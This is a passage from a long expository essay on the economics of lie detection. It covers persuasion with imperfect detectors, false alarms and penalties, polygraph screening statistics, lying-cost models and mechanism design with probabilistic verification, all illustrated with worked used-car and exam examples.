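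Under cheap talk, vague language instead helps the receiver. In *Lies and consequences*, it removes the upper limit on the detection rates at which full revelation is possible. The difference is that senders with the best news are free to stop using vague language. With a perfect detector, an uncommitted owner of a good car would say "good" and be believed, so she would not settle for "sold as seen". Once owners like her had stopped using the phrase, buyers would take it as a bad sign. The committed dealer cannot switch to "good" in this way, so the phrase still covers both her good cars and her bad ones and remains useful to her.

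If the receiver has more than two actions, say because he can buy a few cars or many, even a weak detector lowers the sender's payoff when his initial belief is neither too low nor too high. In that middle range, she can no longer offset the detector exactly by adjusting how often she lies.

### When commitment binds only sometimes

In the cases so far, a better detector has sometimes failed to help the receiver but hasn't harmed him. It can harm him when the sender's commitment is weak. Min and Ederer suppose that the announced rule binds only with some probability, and that otherwise the sender says whatever suits her. The receiver knows this probability but not whether the rule was binding in his case. For example, the dealer's rule might bind for a random third of her cars, while her sales staff describe the rest as they like.

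If an unflagged "good" could sell a car, the staff would say "good" about all 200 of the bad cars they handle. At q = 0.2, the detector would miss 160 of these lies. Even if the dealer's rule were honest about the other 100 bad cars, the cars with an unflagged "good" would be 150 good ones and 160 bad ones, so the buyer would not buy.

The dealer and her staff therefore fall back on what owners of good cars do in the market without commitment when the detector is weak. They call every good car "bad" and hope for a flag, which would prove the car is good. Few cars sell, but the buyer does fairly well because each flag leads him to buy a good car he would otherwise have refused. His payoff is 1/3 + q/6, which rises towards 0.375 as q approaches 0.25.

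At q = 0.25, exactly 150 of the staff's 200 lies go undetected. If the rule is fully honest about the other bad cars, a buyer who sees an unflagged "good" now believes the car is good with probability one half, which is enough for him to buy it. The dealer's sales rise from about 38 cars to 300. The buyer gets all 150 good cars but also 150 bad ones, and his payoff drops back to 0.333. His payoff stays there until q = 0.5 and then rises again.

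The dealer gains most from the better detector. Her promises alone were too weak to make "good" believable, and the detector adds the credibility she lacked. To reach her best payoff, she needs a rule that binds at least half the time with no detector, but only at least a third of the time with q = 0.25. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) finds similar jumps without any lie detection. In its model, a sender commissions a report and can influence it with some probability. Raising that probability can help the receiver, and it can make the sender's payoff fall suddenly.

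In Min and Ederer's model, better detection can harm the receiver because they assume that the players switch to the equilibrium the sender prefers as soon as it becomes available. They show that the strange equilibrium is the only kind possible below q = 0.25, but it remains possible above 0.25. If people went on playing it, the receiver's payoff would keep rising, to 0.417 at q = 0.5.

The equilibrium also depends on a detector that never flags a true statement. If everybody says "bad" and the detector flags honest owners of bad cars more than half as often as it flags lying owners of good ones, a flagged car is more likely to be bad than good, and the buyer refuses it. Honest owners would also have a reason to act nervous to get flagged. The objection that a sender who wants to be caught can lie badly on purpose applies here too. In practice, the owner of a good car would just show the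 buyer an inspection report.

If we set this equilibrium aside and suppose that detection does nothing for the buyer below q = 0.25, his payoff is flat up to q = 0.5 and rises from there, so better detection never hurts him. The case that a better detector may fail to help the receiver is therefore much stronger than the case that it will harm him. Better detection may still cause harm in other ways. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, by Lukyanov and Safaryan, studies a committed sender whose audience can check claims at a cost. Her verifiable claims must be true in that model, so when checking becomes cheaper, she chooses to send less informative messages instead of lying more.

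### Who can commit to a rule for lying?

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of real commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Prosecutors have their own reasons to disclose unfavourable evidence. Tobacco companies commission outside studies whose results they could not easily suppress or distort. A soft drink maker can run a taste test in public.

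These are good examples of persuasion, but most fit lie detection badly because the sender chooses what evidence to produce and then cannot easily misreport it. If a forensic test wrongly points to an innocent defendant, a prosecutor who reports the result accurately has not lied. Min and Ederer's model requires a more unusual sender, one who commits to making false statements at a certain rate. A school's grading policy comes closer, if we count a high grade for a weak student as a lie.

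Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, argues that the assumption suits campaigning politicians poorly, because the pressure to win makes them unlikely to be able to resist a useful exaggeration. It suits partisan and state-controlled media better. Their managers don't dictate every story, but they do issue general guidance, which amounts roughly to a policy on how often to lie when the news is bad.

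Little adds that the sender also needs a fairly good idea of what the audience believes and how sure it must be before it acts. The dealer knows that her buyers act once their belief reaches one half, so she can work out exactly how many lies to add when detection improves. If buyers instead responded a little to every change in belief, and her payoff rose in proportion, every reporting rule would give her the same average payoff.

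In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2021) study a weaker substitute for a binding rule, in which outsiders can observe how often the sender uses each message but not whether she uses it in the right cases. Her policy is credible if she cannot gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies unchanged. The dealer's policy at q = 0.25 is credible in this sense. If she swapped the labels of a good car called "good" and a bad car called "bad", the good car would sell only if the detector flagged the lie, with probability 0.25, and the bad car only if the lie escaped detection, with probability 0.75. Together they would still produce one sale on average. A public record of how often she says "good" could therefore replace a promise, but only because every sale is worth the same to her. In a market for lemons, where good cars are worth more to their sellers, Lin and Liu find that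 the seller cannot credibly disclose anything useful.

Another substitute is evidence that nobody can fake. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who runs tests in private and reveals only the results she likes. Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 50 percent chance of being good and will approve it if that rises to 75 percent. The firm can always run one test, and after each test there is a 50 percent chance that it can run another. In equilibrium, it uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass only 20 percent of the time, repeats it as often as it can, and submits a single pass. Bad products end up with a pass a third of the time. The regulator allows for the hidden failures, concludes that the product has exactly a 75 percent chance of being good, and approves it. The firm does as well as it would with full commitment.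 A lie detector would detect nothing here, since every result the firm submits is genuine.

Lying may not keep increasing with the detection probability q when the sender can misreport evidence. Min and Ederer cite work by Luo and Rozenas in which the sender designs an investigation and can then lie about its result. She lies only when q is intermediate.

Commitment may not be enough to produce the predicted behaviour either. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler gave laboratory subjects the dealer's problem, with a prior of one third and binding rules that the receiver could see. Senders did not lie more as the detection rate rose from 0 to 75 percent, so the detector helped receivers.

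### What the political examples can show

Min and Ederer introduce their result with examples from politics. Donald Trump made over 20,000 false or misleading claims during his first term, and they note that he lied more often as fact-checking and media attention increased. George Santos, a congressman from New York, kept lying after journalists had documented his earlier lies. Accounts on X kept spreading debunked claims and gaining followers.

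The rise in Trump's false claims is the only one of these that matches the prediction of more lying, and it has several other explanations. More false claims attract more fact-checkers, so the rise could have led to more fact-checking rather than resulted from it. A politician who speaks more often will make more false claims even if the share of false ones stays the same. The count also includes misleading statements, which are not lies in the model. Santos failed to stop lying, which is different from lying more because detection improved. His case also ended with his expulsion from Congress, a penalty that the model leaves out. Labels did not deter the owners of the X accounts, but an audience that enjoys the content would explain this just as well.

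Min and Ederer also cite research by Nyhan and colleagues, who found that fact-checks have minimal effects on how people evaluate candidates. This finding does not support the claim that weak detection makes no difference, because the mechanism is different. In the model, receivers respond strongly to a flag, but detection fails to help them because the sender changes what she says. When an experiment uses a fact-check of an existing speech, the speaker has no chance to adapt. If the audience's evaluations barely move, it is probably because people do not take the correction into account when they judge the candidate.

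The result also spread in a stronger form than the model supports. Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022) included the qualification "under some conditions" in the text but not in the title. One of those conditions is a committed sender, and even with one, the additional false statements do not leave readers worse informed. A test of the mechanism would look at the claims that fact-checkers do not flag. If Min and Ederer are right, heavier checking should at first make people more willing to believe those claims, and politicians should respond by lying more.

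## Detectors that sometimes flag true statements

The detectors in the last two sections only made the mistake of missing some lies. Most real detectors also flag some true statements, so a flag doesn't prove that the sender lied, and a sender who tells the truth may still be flagged.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that every flag costs the sender a penalty F, and that a lie brings her a gain g whether or not the detector flags it. If she lies, she gains g and loses qF on average. If she tells the truth, she still loses rF on average. Honesty therefore pays only if

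(q − r) × F ≥ g

If a detector flags lies with probability q = 0.6 and true statements with probability r = 0.1, the penalty for being flagged must be at least 2g to deter a lie that gains the speaker g. The minimum would be 1.67g without false alarms and 3.33g if r were 0.3. If q equals r, no penalty is large enough, because the speaker's expected penalty is the same whether she lies or tells the truth.

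The same condition appears in the economics of crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit Png with observing that both kinds of judicial error weaken deterrence. Acquitting guilty people lowers the expected punishment for breaking the law, and convicting innocent people raises the expected punishment for obeying it. Deterrence depends only on the difference between these two expected punishments, so an extra percentage point of either error weakens it equally.

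This holds for people who care only about their average payoff. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that false convictions do more damage if people are risk-averse. The same fine hurts such people more when they have less money, and an innocent person who is fined doesn't have the stolen money that a thief still has after paying.

They tested this with students who could take 10 euros from another participant and risked a fine of 10 euros. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29 percent stole. The share rose to 81 percent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5 percent when all thieves paid it but so did half of the honest participants. In a second experiment, in which each student made a single decision, the last two figures were 75 and 92 percent. The gap between them reversed when the experimenters changed how much money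 the students started with, which suggests that it came from risk aversion rather than a special dislike of wrongful punishment. However, the fine was only as large as the gain, so in every version a thief ended up with at least as much money as an honest participant could have had. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to false convictions, but not how much a few of them would matter if the penalty were well above the gain.

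Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the standard argument confuses two kinds of mistake. Someone thinking of robbing a bank might one day go to prison for another person's robbery, but she runs that risk whether or not she robs the bank, so it gives her no direct reason to rob it. The argument works only for mistakes about what a person did, such as a faulty speed reading. A lie detector's false alarm is this kind of mistake, because it concerns the statement the sender has just made. If she lies, she exchanges the risk r for the larger risk q.

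Lando also points out that errors may produce too much caution instead of too little, since a driver who distrusts speed cameras can drive well below the limit. Senders can be cautious too, by hedging or saying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, models the trade-off, in which a lower burden of proof deters more harm but also discourages harmless acts.

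The size of this effect follows from the condition above. If F is just large enough to deter lying, each true statement costs the sender an average of

r × g / (q − r)

With q = 0.6, a truthful speaker's expected penalty is 0.2g when r is 0.1 and g when r is 0.3. In the second case, anyone who gains less from telling the truth than a liar gains from lying would do better to stay silent.

### Why complete honesty undermines the flags

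In the used-car market with q = 0.6 and no false alarms, a fine above two thirds of the value of a sale was enough to stop owners of bad cars from lying. The fine could be that low because a caught liar also lost the sale.

Now let r be 0.1. If the fine made every seller honest, every flag would be a false alarm, and buyers would be right to ignore it. A liar could then sell her car even with a flag on it, so the fine would have to deter her by itself, and to do that it would need to be worth at least two sales.

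When the fine is worth between 0.8 and 2 sales, some sellers with bad cars lie and others tell the truth. Of 300 sellers, about 17 of the 200 with bad cars lie. The detector flags 10 of their lies, along with 10 of the 100 true claims of "good". A car with a flagged "good" is therefore good with probability one half, and the buyer buys some of these cars and refuses others. If fewer sellers lied, he would buy all of these cars despite the flags and lying would be profitable, while if more lied, he would refuse them all and lying would be unprofitable. The detector also flags about 18 sellers who truthfully call their cars bad, so honest sellers pay about three quarters of the fines.

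False alarms also rule out the fully revealing equilibria in *Lies and consequences*, where the flag has no cost of its own and the receiver deters lies by responding to flags with an extreme action. Suppose everyone is honest and r is even slightly above zero. A flag on "the state is 0.4" must then be a false alarm, so the receiver's best response is 0.4. He can no longer credibly threaten to choose 1, so senders will exaggerate. Some almost honest equilibrium might survive, as it does in the car market, but the finding that a 4 percent detection rate can support complete honesty holds only if the detector never flags the truth.

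### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Lies can also be rare for reasons unrelated to the detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, in which examiners infer lying from physiological signs such as heart rate. The examiners can set the test to flag more people or fewer.

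| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Detection rate q | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate r | 16% | 0.4% |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The percentages below follow from the council's counts of people. If half of the employees were spies, 83 percent of those who failed the sensitive test would be spies. If 10 in 10,000 were spies, only 0.5 percent of those who failed would be. The second figure is lower because spies are rarer, since the test is equally good in both cases.

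The strict test is right about more than 99.5 percent of employees, as the council points out. Passing everyone without a test would be more accurate still, at 99.9 percent.

Both settings assume an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. The National Research Council considered this better than polygraphs could be expected to achieve. It reported a median index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and judged that such studies overstate accuracy in the field.

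If lies are rare enough, a receiver may do best to ignore flags. Pawlick and colleagues give an example from network security, where the sender is a company defending its network and the receiver is an attacker. Some of the company's computers are honeypots, decoys disguised as machines in normal use. The attacker's detector flags 90 percent of honeypots, but also 30 percent of real machines. If fewer than 19 percent of the computers are honeypots, he attacks every computer, flagged or not. The company might prefer him to have a better detector, because he would then act on its flags and leave alone the real machines it flagged by mistake.

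### A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong

The attacker and the company have directly opposed interests. The simplest version of Pawlick and colleagues' model has two equally likely states. The receiver wants to guess the state, and the sender wants him to guess wrong. If she always told the truth, he would believe her, so she would do better to lie. If she always lied, he could learn the truth by reversing what she said. She therefore has to mix lies with true statements, in proportions that depend on the detector.

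A cautious detector might have q = 0.6 and r = 0.1, and a sensitive one q = 0.9 and r = 0.4. In equilibrium, 1,300 statements divide up as follows with each detector.

| | Cautious detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, flagged | 540 | 360 |
| Lies, not flagged | 360 | 40 |
| True statements, flagged | 40 | 360 |
| True statements, not flagged | 360 | 540 |
| Share of statements that are lies | 69% | 31% |
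| Share of guesses that are right | 69% | 69% |

With the cautious detector, a flagged statement is almost certainly a lie, so the receiver assumes the opposite. An unflagged statement is equally likely to be true or false. If it were more likely to be true, he would always believe it and the sender would lie more, and if it were less likely, he would never believe it and she would lie less. With the sensitive detector, flagged statements are equally likely to be true or false, and the receiver believes all the unflagged ones.

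In general, the share of lies is (1 − r)/(2 − q − r) when q is below 1 − r, and r/(q + r) when q is above it. (The sender's strategies as printed in Pawlick and colleagues' two main theorems would give 86 and 14 percent for these detectors. Those figures don't leave the receiver indifferent, as an equilibrium of this kind requires. The formulas here follow from the paper's appendix, and the same calculation reproduces its honeypot example.)

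The sender lies more than twice as often with the cautious detector, yet the receiver does equally well. He could be right 69 percent of the time by reversing every message when the detector is cautious, or by believing every message when it is sensitive. A habitual liar reveals as much as a habitually honest person if the listener knows which one he is dealing with. The two games are the same apart from their labels. If we swap "true" with "false" and "flag" with "no flag" in the cautious detector's column, we get the sensitive detector's column. The share of true statements is therefore a poor measure of how much information the receiver gets.

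The receiver needs the detector, even though one of these simple rules would make him right just as often if the first sender didn't respond to it. If he reversed every message, she would switch to telling the truth. In equilibrium he reverses every flagged message and believes unflagged ones 77 percent of the time, which makes him right 69 percent of the time whatever she does. Without a detector he could guarantee himself only 50 percent.

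Both detectors have the same difference between q and r. Pawlick and colleagues' numerical results suggest that for a given difference, the receiver does best with a detector that misses lies as often as it flags true statements. Here that detector has q = 0.75 and r = 0.25, and the receiver would be right 75 percent of the time. The sender's behaviour changes abruptly at this point, from lying about 75 percent of the time when the detector is very slightly more cautious to about 25 percent when it is very slightly more sensitive. The receiver's results would hardly change.

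Pawlick and colleagues recommend sensitive detectors when truthful communication is a goal in itself. That makes sense if some listeners take statements literally and have no detector, because a sender who lies 69 percent of the time would mislead them badly. But their model has no such listeners, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit.

### False alarms when the sender can commit

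False alarms hurt a sender with commitment even when they don't hurt the receiver. Suppose the dealer with a binding rule now has 900 cars, of which 300 are good. With q = 0.25 and no false alarms, she lies about 400 of the 600 bad cars. The detector misses 300 of these lies, so she sells 600 cars.

If r is 0.05, the detector also flags 15 of the good cars. Buyers refuse these, because most flagged cars are bad. That leaves 285 good cars with an unflagged "good", so the dealer can sell only 285 bad ones along with them. She therefore cuts her lies from 400 to 380, and her sales fall to 570. The buyers miss 15 good cars but avoid 15 more bad ones, so they still make the right decision on 600 cars.

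Min and Ederer prove that this happens whenever detection is weak and false alarms are rare enough. The sender gets 1 − r times her payoff without a detector, and the receiver's payoff doesn't change. So weak detection hurts the sender only because it sometimes flags true statements.

In this example, "rare enough" means that r is below about 0.09. Above that, the cases in Min and Ederer's proof imply that the dealer does better by reversing her language. At r = 0.1 she calls every good car "bad", along with 250 of the bad ones, and buyers take all 550. They now make the right decision on 650 cars, so they gain from a detector that makes more mistakes. Like the dealer's earlier lies about good cars, this is more a curiosity than a realistic prediction. But it shows that a receiver cannot judge a detector by its error rates alone when the sender chooses her language to suit the detector.

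### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. This is true of polygraphs, phishing filters and classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Lowering the threshold raises both q and r. Plotting q against r for every threshold gives a curve, and the two polygraph settings are points on one such curve.

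If the number of liars is fixed, the choice between detector settings depends on how much harm each error does. Moving from the strict polygraph setting to the sensitive one catches 6 more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees. This is worthwhile only if catching one spy justifies about 260 more false accusations.

The best threshold for deterring lies depends on whether the designer wants to keep penalties low or to spare honest senders. The smallest penalty that deters lying is g/(q − r), so keeping penalties low means making q − r as large as possible. The sensitive polygraph setting would need a penalty of about 1.6g to deter lying, and the strict one about 5.1g. But an honest sender would lose 0.25g on average under the sensitive setting and only 0.02g under the strict one. To spare honest senders, the designer should make the ratio of q to r as large as possible, which usually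 means flagging few statements and punishing each flag heavily.

Gary Becker made a similar argument for large fines and infrequent enforcement, and Polinsky and Shavell describe its limits. Nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and risk-averse people suffer from even a small chance of a ruinous one. If people are risk-averse, the possibility of mistakes generally lowers the best penalty. A strict detector with a moderate penalty may then fail to deter lying at all.

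Legal systems seem to have settled this trade-off differently. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common law's standard of proof may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, while the higher standard in civil-law countries also reflects a wish to avoid errors for their own sake.

The person who sets the threshold often isn't the one harmed by false accusations. Before Congress banned most private employers from using polygraphs, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). An employer who turned away an honest applicant could usually hire another, but the applicant lost the job. Government agencies, which the ban exempted, have more reason to avoid false accusations because they can lose skilled staff who are hard to replace. The US Department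 of Energy later cut its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, that would reduce the number wrongly failed from about 3,200 to 400 at most.

Treating a flag only as a reason to investigate also helps protect honest people. The National Research Council said agencies should use polygraph results this way if they used them at all. Suppose an investigation confirms 80 percent of the lies that the sensitive setting flags and clears 90 percent of the honest people it flags. If only confirmed lies lead to a penalty, q is 0.64 and r is 0.016. The penalty needed is still about 1.6g, but an honest sender's average loss falls from 0.25g to about 0.03g, not counting the burden of the investigation. This requires a second check that is much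 more accurate than the first. Doctors often have one when they screen for disease, but the council found that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph.

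## Detectors that catch large lies more often than small ones

The detectors described so far catch small and large lies equally often. Real checks usually catch big lies more often, because a big lie contradicts more evidence. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, give the example of a committee member who prefers proposal A to B and B to C. He wrote in a private email that A was better than B, and he told some supporters that A was better than C. If he ranks B first and A second when he votes, only the email can expose him, but if he ranks A last, the supporters can too.

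### How far to exaggerate

According to *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), an effective lie should be as big as possible without being noticed, so its best size depends on how good the receiver is at detecting lies. A simple calculation, which is not a model from the literature, illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose that the receiver believes every unflagged claim. A sender who overstates the state by s gains s if she gets away with it. If the detector catches her, the receiver learns the true state, so she gains nothing, and she also pays a penalty L. The detection rate is 1 − e^(−ks), which is zero for a true statement and approaches 1 for very large lies. A higher k means a more sensitive detector. Her expected gain is

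s × e^(−ks) − L × (1 − e^(−ks))

The best lie has size 1/k − L, or zero if kL is at least 1. With k = 2 and L = 0.2, she exaggerates by 0.3 and gets caught 45 percent of the time. If the detector caught 45 percent of lies regardless of their size, she would exaggerate as much as she could.

Doubling k to 4 cuts the exaggeration to 0.05 and the share of lies caught to 18 percent. The detector is better, but the lies are so small that it catches a smaller share of them. With no penalty (L = 0), the sender gets caught 63 percent of the time whatever k is, because she halves the size of her lies whenever the detector becomes twice as sensitive. The share of lies caught is therefore a poor measure of how good such a detector is.

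### A receiver who expects exaggeration

A receiver who knows k and L can work out that claims are 0.3 too high. As in cheap talk, if he subtracts this from every unflagged claim, the sender exaggerates more, here by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The detector deters her less once he discounts her claims, because she has less to lose. When the receiver believed her, being caught exaggerating by 0.3 meant losing that 0.3 and suffering the penalty. Once he discounts by 0.3, the same exaggeration gains her nothing even if it goes undetected, so being caught means only the penalty.

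*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives the nearest full theory. Kartik replaces detection with a direct cost that rises faster and faster as the lie gets bigger. This cost does not fall when the receiver discounts the sender's claim, so the exaggeration settles at a definite size. In Kartik's worked example, the sender and receiver have the preferences from Crawford and Sobel's model with bias b, and a lie of size s costs the sender c × s².

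With b = 0.1 and c = 1, a sender at 0.5 claims 0.6. The receiver expects this and chooses 0.5, so the lie deceives nobody and she still bears its cost. She can't simply stop exaggerating, because the receiver would take an honest "0.5" for an exaggeration by a sender at 0.4. In general, a sender whose claim is m exaggerates by

(b/c) × (1 − e^(−cm/b))

The sender in the lowest state tells the truth, and senders in higher states exaggerate by an amount that approaches b/c. Claims cannot exceed 1, so in this example all senders above 0.86 claim 1, and the receiver responds with 0.93.

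| Lying cost c | Claim at state 0.5 | Senders who claim 1 | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.853 | 38% | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 14% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 4% | 0.000005 |

These figures follow from Kartik's equations and are for the equilibrium in which everyone who claims 1 gets the same response. If the receiver instead let the sender decide, his loss would be b², or 0.01, which is less than the 0.031 he loses under cheap talk but more than he loses in any row of the table. Kartik finds, partly by numerical analysis, that when c is at least 0.25 the receiver does better by listening than by delegating, whatever the bias. As c approaches zero, almost everybody claims the highest state, and the receiver learns only what senders convey by wording that claim in different ways, as in cheap talk.

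### When a lying cost can stand in for detection

Kartik suggests that such a cost could come from a fixed chance of detection, with penalties that rise ever faster with the size of the lie. This explanation works well if the lie is discovered after the receiver has acted, as when a tax office pays a refund and audits the claim two years later.

If the flag in the illustration came too late to affect the receiver's decision, the sender would keep her gain and face an expected penalty of 0.2 × (1 − e^(−2s)), which never exceeds 0.2. She would exaggerate as much as possible instead of by 0.3. This expected penalty rises fastest for small lies, the opposite of what Kartik assumes, so Kartik's results don't apply to it.

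A prompt flag would also give Kartik's receiver new information about the state. Among the senders who claim 1 in the worked example, one at 0.87 lies by 0.13 and one at 0.99 lies by 0.01. A detector with k = 2 would flag the first with probability 23 percent and the second with probability 2 percent, so the receiver could infer from a flag that the state was probably near the bottom of the group's range.

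Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*. When lies are detectable, the receiver has some control over the effective penalty for a lie, because it depends partly on what he does after a failed check.

### Why the smallest lies matter most

Ball and Kattwinkel use mechanism design, in which the receiver commits in advance to how he will respond to each report and test result. In their main application, the receiver is a seller who wants to charge more to buyers who value a good more, so buyers want to understate their valuations.

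Suppose that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the good costs nothing to produce. Without a detector, the seller's best option is to charge everybody 0.5, which earns an average of 0.25 per buyer. If the seller has the detector with k = 2, and a buyer who gets caught leaves without the good but pays no fine, Ball and Kattwinkel's formulas give a price that rises with the reported valuation, from 0.36 at a valuation of 0.36 to 0.64 at a valuation of 1. Average revenue rises to 0.30 per buyer. A buyer with a valuation of 1 could report 0.7 and pay only 0.45, but she would escape detection just 55 percent of the time, so she prefers to report honestly.

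The seller's gain depends on how often the detector catches very small lies. A detector that catches a lie of size s with probability 1 − e^(−10s²) would catch 92 percent of lies of size 0.5, compared with 63 percent for the first detector, but it would miss nearly all tiny ones. If the seller wanted honest reports, this detector would not raise his revenue above 0.25. Buyers could always slightly understate their valuations with almost no risk of being caught, so he would have to leave them as much surplus as he would without a detector.

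The same is true of the exaggerating sender. A tiny exaggeration of s gains her s and adds about kL × s to her expected penalty, so she is honest only if kL is at least 1. If the detection rate were 1 − e^(−10s²), no penalty would make her completely honest. By contrast, a detector that catches 45 percent of all lies, however small, deters every exaggeration below 0.16 but no larger ones when L = 0.2.

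Caragiannis and colleagues study a detector that always catches lies above a certain size and never catches smaller ones. They prove that if people's possible preferences form a continuous range, the receiver can't get honest answers to any more questions with this detector than without it. If people can't gain from any small lie, they can't gain from a big one either, because a big lie amounts to a series of small steps. The same holds for voting, where they show that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem remains true even if voters can only lie by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their ranking. The theorem says that with three or more candidates, any voting rule under which every candidate can win and no voter can gain by lying makes one voter a dictator.

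However, the receiver may be able to learn what he needs from dishonest answers. Suppose that job applicants are weak, adequate or strong, and that each can overstate her ability by one level without getting caught. An employer wants to hire everyone except the weak. If he hires applicants who claim to be adequate, the weak will make that claim. If he hires only those who claim to be strong, he excludes the weak, who would be caught making that claim, but he gets the adequate applicants only because they lie.

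Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave a condition under which a receiver loses nothing by considering only rules that people answer honestly. The condition is that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. The job applicants break it because the weak can pass as adequate and the adequate as strong, but the weak cannot pass as strong. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the condition to imperfect detectors. If honest people always pass, A's chance of passing as C must be at least her chance of passing as B times B's chance of passing as C. A fixed-rate detector and the one with rate 1 − e^(−ks) meet this condition, but the one with rate 1 − e^(−10s²) does not.

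### How much punishment is available

If payments can be large enough, the detection rate hardly matters. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the receiver can promise everyone a large sum that they forfeit if caught lying. Then only lies that are never caught limit what he can learn from honest reports. Their proof requires every other lie to have some minimum chance of detection, so it does not cover a detector whose rate approaches zero as lies become arbitrarily small. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) shows that, with large fines, the average number of people the receiver has to check need not grow with the number of participants.

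Most real punishments have limits. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a teacher whose students report their own scores on a home exam. The teacher can retest some of them in class, but he must never give an honest student less than her true score, and he can't give a cheat less than zero. Before the retest he can see the claimed score but not the size of any lie, and the best retesting rate rises with the claimed score.

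One optimal rule gives every student who claims 0.5 or less a mark of 0.5 without a retest. The teacher retests 37.5 percent of students who claim 0.8 and half of those who claim 1. A cheat who makes either claim gets 0.5 on average, which she could have had without lying. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests 15 percent of the class, and marks are 0.125 too high on average. To mark everyone accurately, he would have to retest everyone.

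### Penalising lies or penalising deception

All these penalties are for saying something false. *Truth and Deception*, by Bertomeu and Cheynel, compares them with penalties for leaving the receiver with a false belief. The two kinds of penalty differ when the available language describes the facts poorly, as when a job applicant's grades understate her ability. Reporting her grades accurately would give the employer the wrong impression, while inflating them a little might lead the employer to judge her correctly.

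In the model, one penalty grows with the distance between the sender's report and the literal truth, and another grows with the distance between the receiver's belief and what the sender knows. The sender always wants the receiver to believe that the state is higher. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which the sender knows the state exactly and the error in the language has the same variance as the state. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the state.

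| Lying cost | Deception cost | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty | Sender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

If both costs start at 1, raising the lying cost to 10 nearly eliminates exaggeration but leaves the receiver less well informed, because the sender sticks to the literal wording even when it misleads. If the deception cost rises to 10 instead, the sender corrects for the flaws in the language. She also exaggerates more, but by a predictable amount that the receiver can subtract.

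The last two rows leave the receiver equally well informed, but the sender's cost is almost five times as high in the last one. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour a high deception cost with some tolerance for lying. As the lying cost approaches zero, the receiver comes to learn everything the sender knows, but the sender's exaggeration grows without limit. In Kartik's model, the receiver instead learns less as the lying cost approaches zero, because claims have an upper limit and nearly every sender ends up making the highest possible claim.

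Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty for messages that are both untrue and deceptive. A high deception cost can bring the receiver close to full information at almost no expected cost to the sender. They treat this as a conceptual result because their formula gives some messages a negative penalty.

Deception is harder to penalise than lying, because an enforcer has to establish what the sender knew and what the receiver came to believe. US securities law penalises both to some extent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while courts usually award damages only for losses that the misstatement caused. A detector of literal falsehoods helps mainly with punishing the misstatements themselves. If the language is a poor guide to the facts, relying on such a detector alone could make senders more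 truthful but leave receivers less well informed.

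## When checking a claim costs the receiver something

A teacher who retests some of his students can announce in advance how many he will retest. Many receivers instead decide whether to check a claim after they hear it, and check only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions, because if nobody lied, receivers would have no reason to check, and lying would then be safe.

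In the used-car market, suppose that checking a claim costs the buyer a tenth of the value of a right decision, and that a liar he catches pays a fine worth one sale. In equilibrium, all 100 owners of good cars and about 11 of the 200 owners of bad ones say "good", and buyers check half of these claims. A tenth of the claims are false, so a check is worth what it costs. Buyers would stop checking if fewer owners lied, and would check every claim if more did. If the fine were raised to four sales, buyers would check only a fifth of the claims, but about 11 owners would still lie, because the number of lies depends on the cost of a check.

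Without a fine, an owner of a bad car loses nothing by lying, so buyers would have to check every claim of "good" to make her indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the checks missed even 1 percent of lies, all 200 owners would lie, because a small chance of a sale is better than none.

### Which claims the receiver checks

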